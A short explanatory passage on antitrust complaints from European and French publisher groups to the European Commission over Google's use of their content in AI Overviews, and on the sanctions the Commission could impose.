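Publishers have continued to file complaints. The European Publishers Council filed one in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google Faces EU Antitrust Challenge From Publishers Over AI* (2026). Five French organisations announced another on 29 October, three months after AI Overviews launched in France. They represent magazines, the specialist press, online publishers and digital marketing businesses, according to Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026). The organisations said publishers had no effective control over how Google used their content, although the switch had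 been available worldwide for about two months. Their public statement included no traffic figures, and they did not publish the complaint.

The French complaint is the latest public step in the case. The Commission could impose binding changes on Google or fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. It has no legal deadline for finishing the investigation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission to investigate Google's AI practices*.
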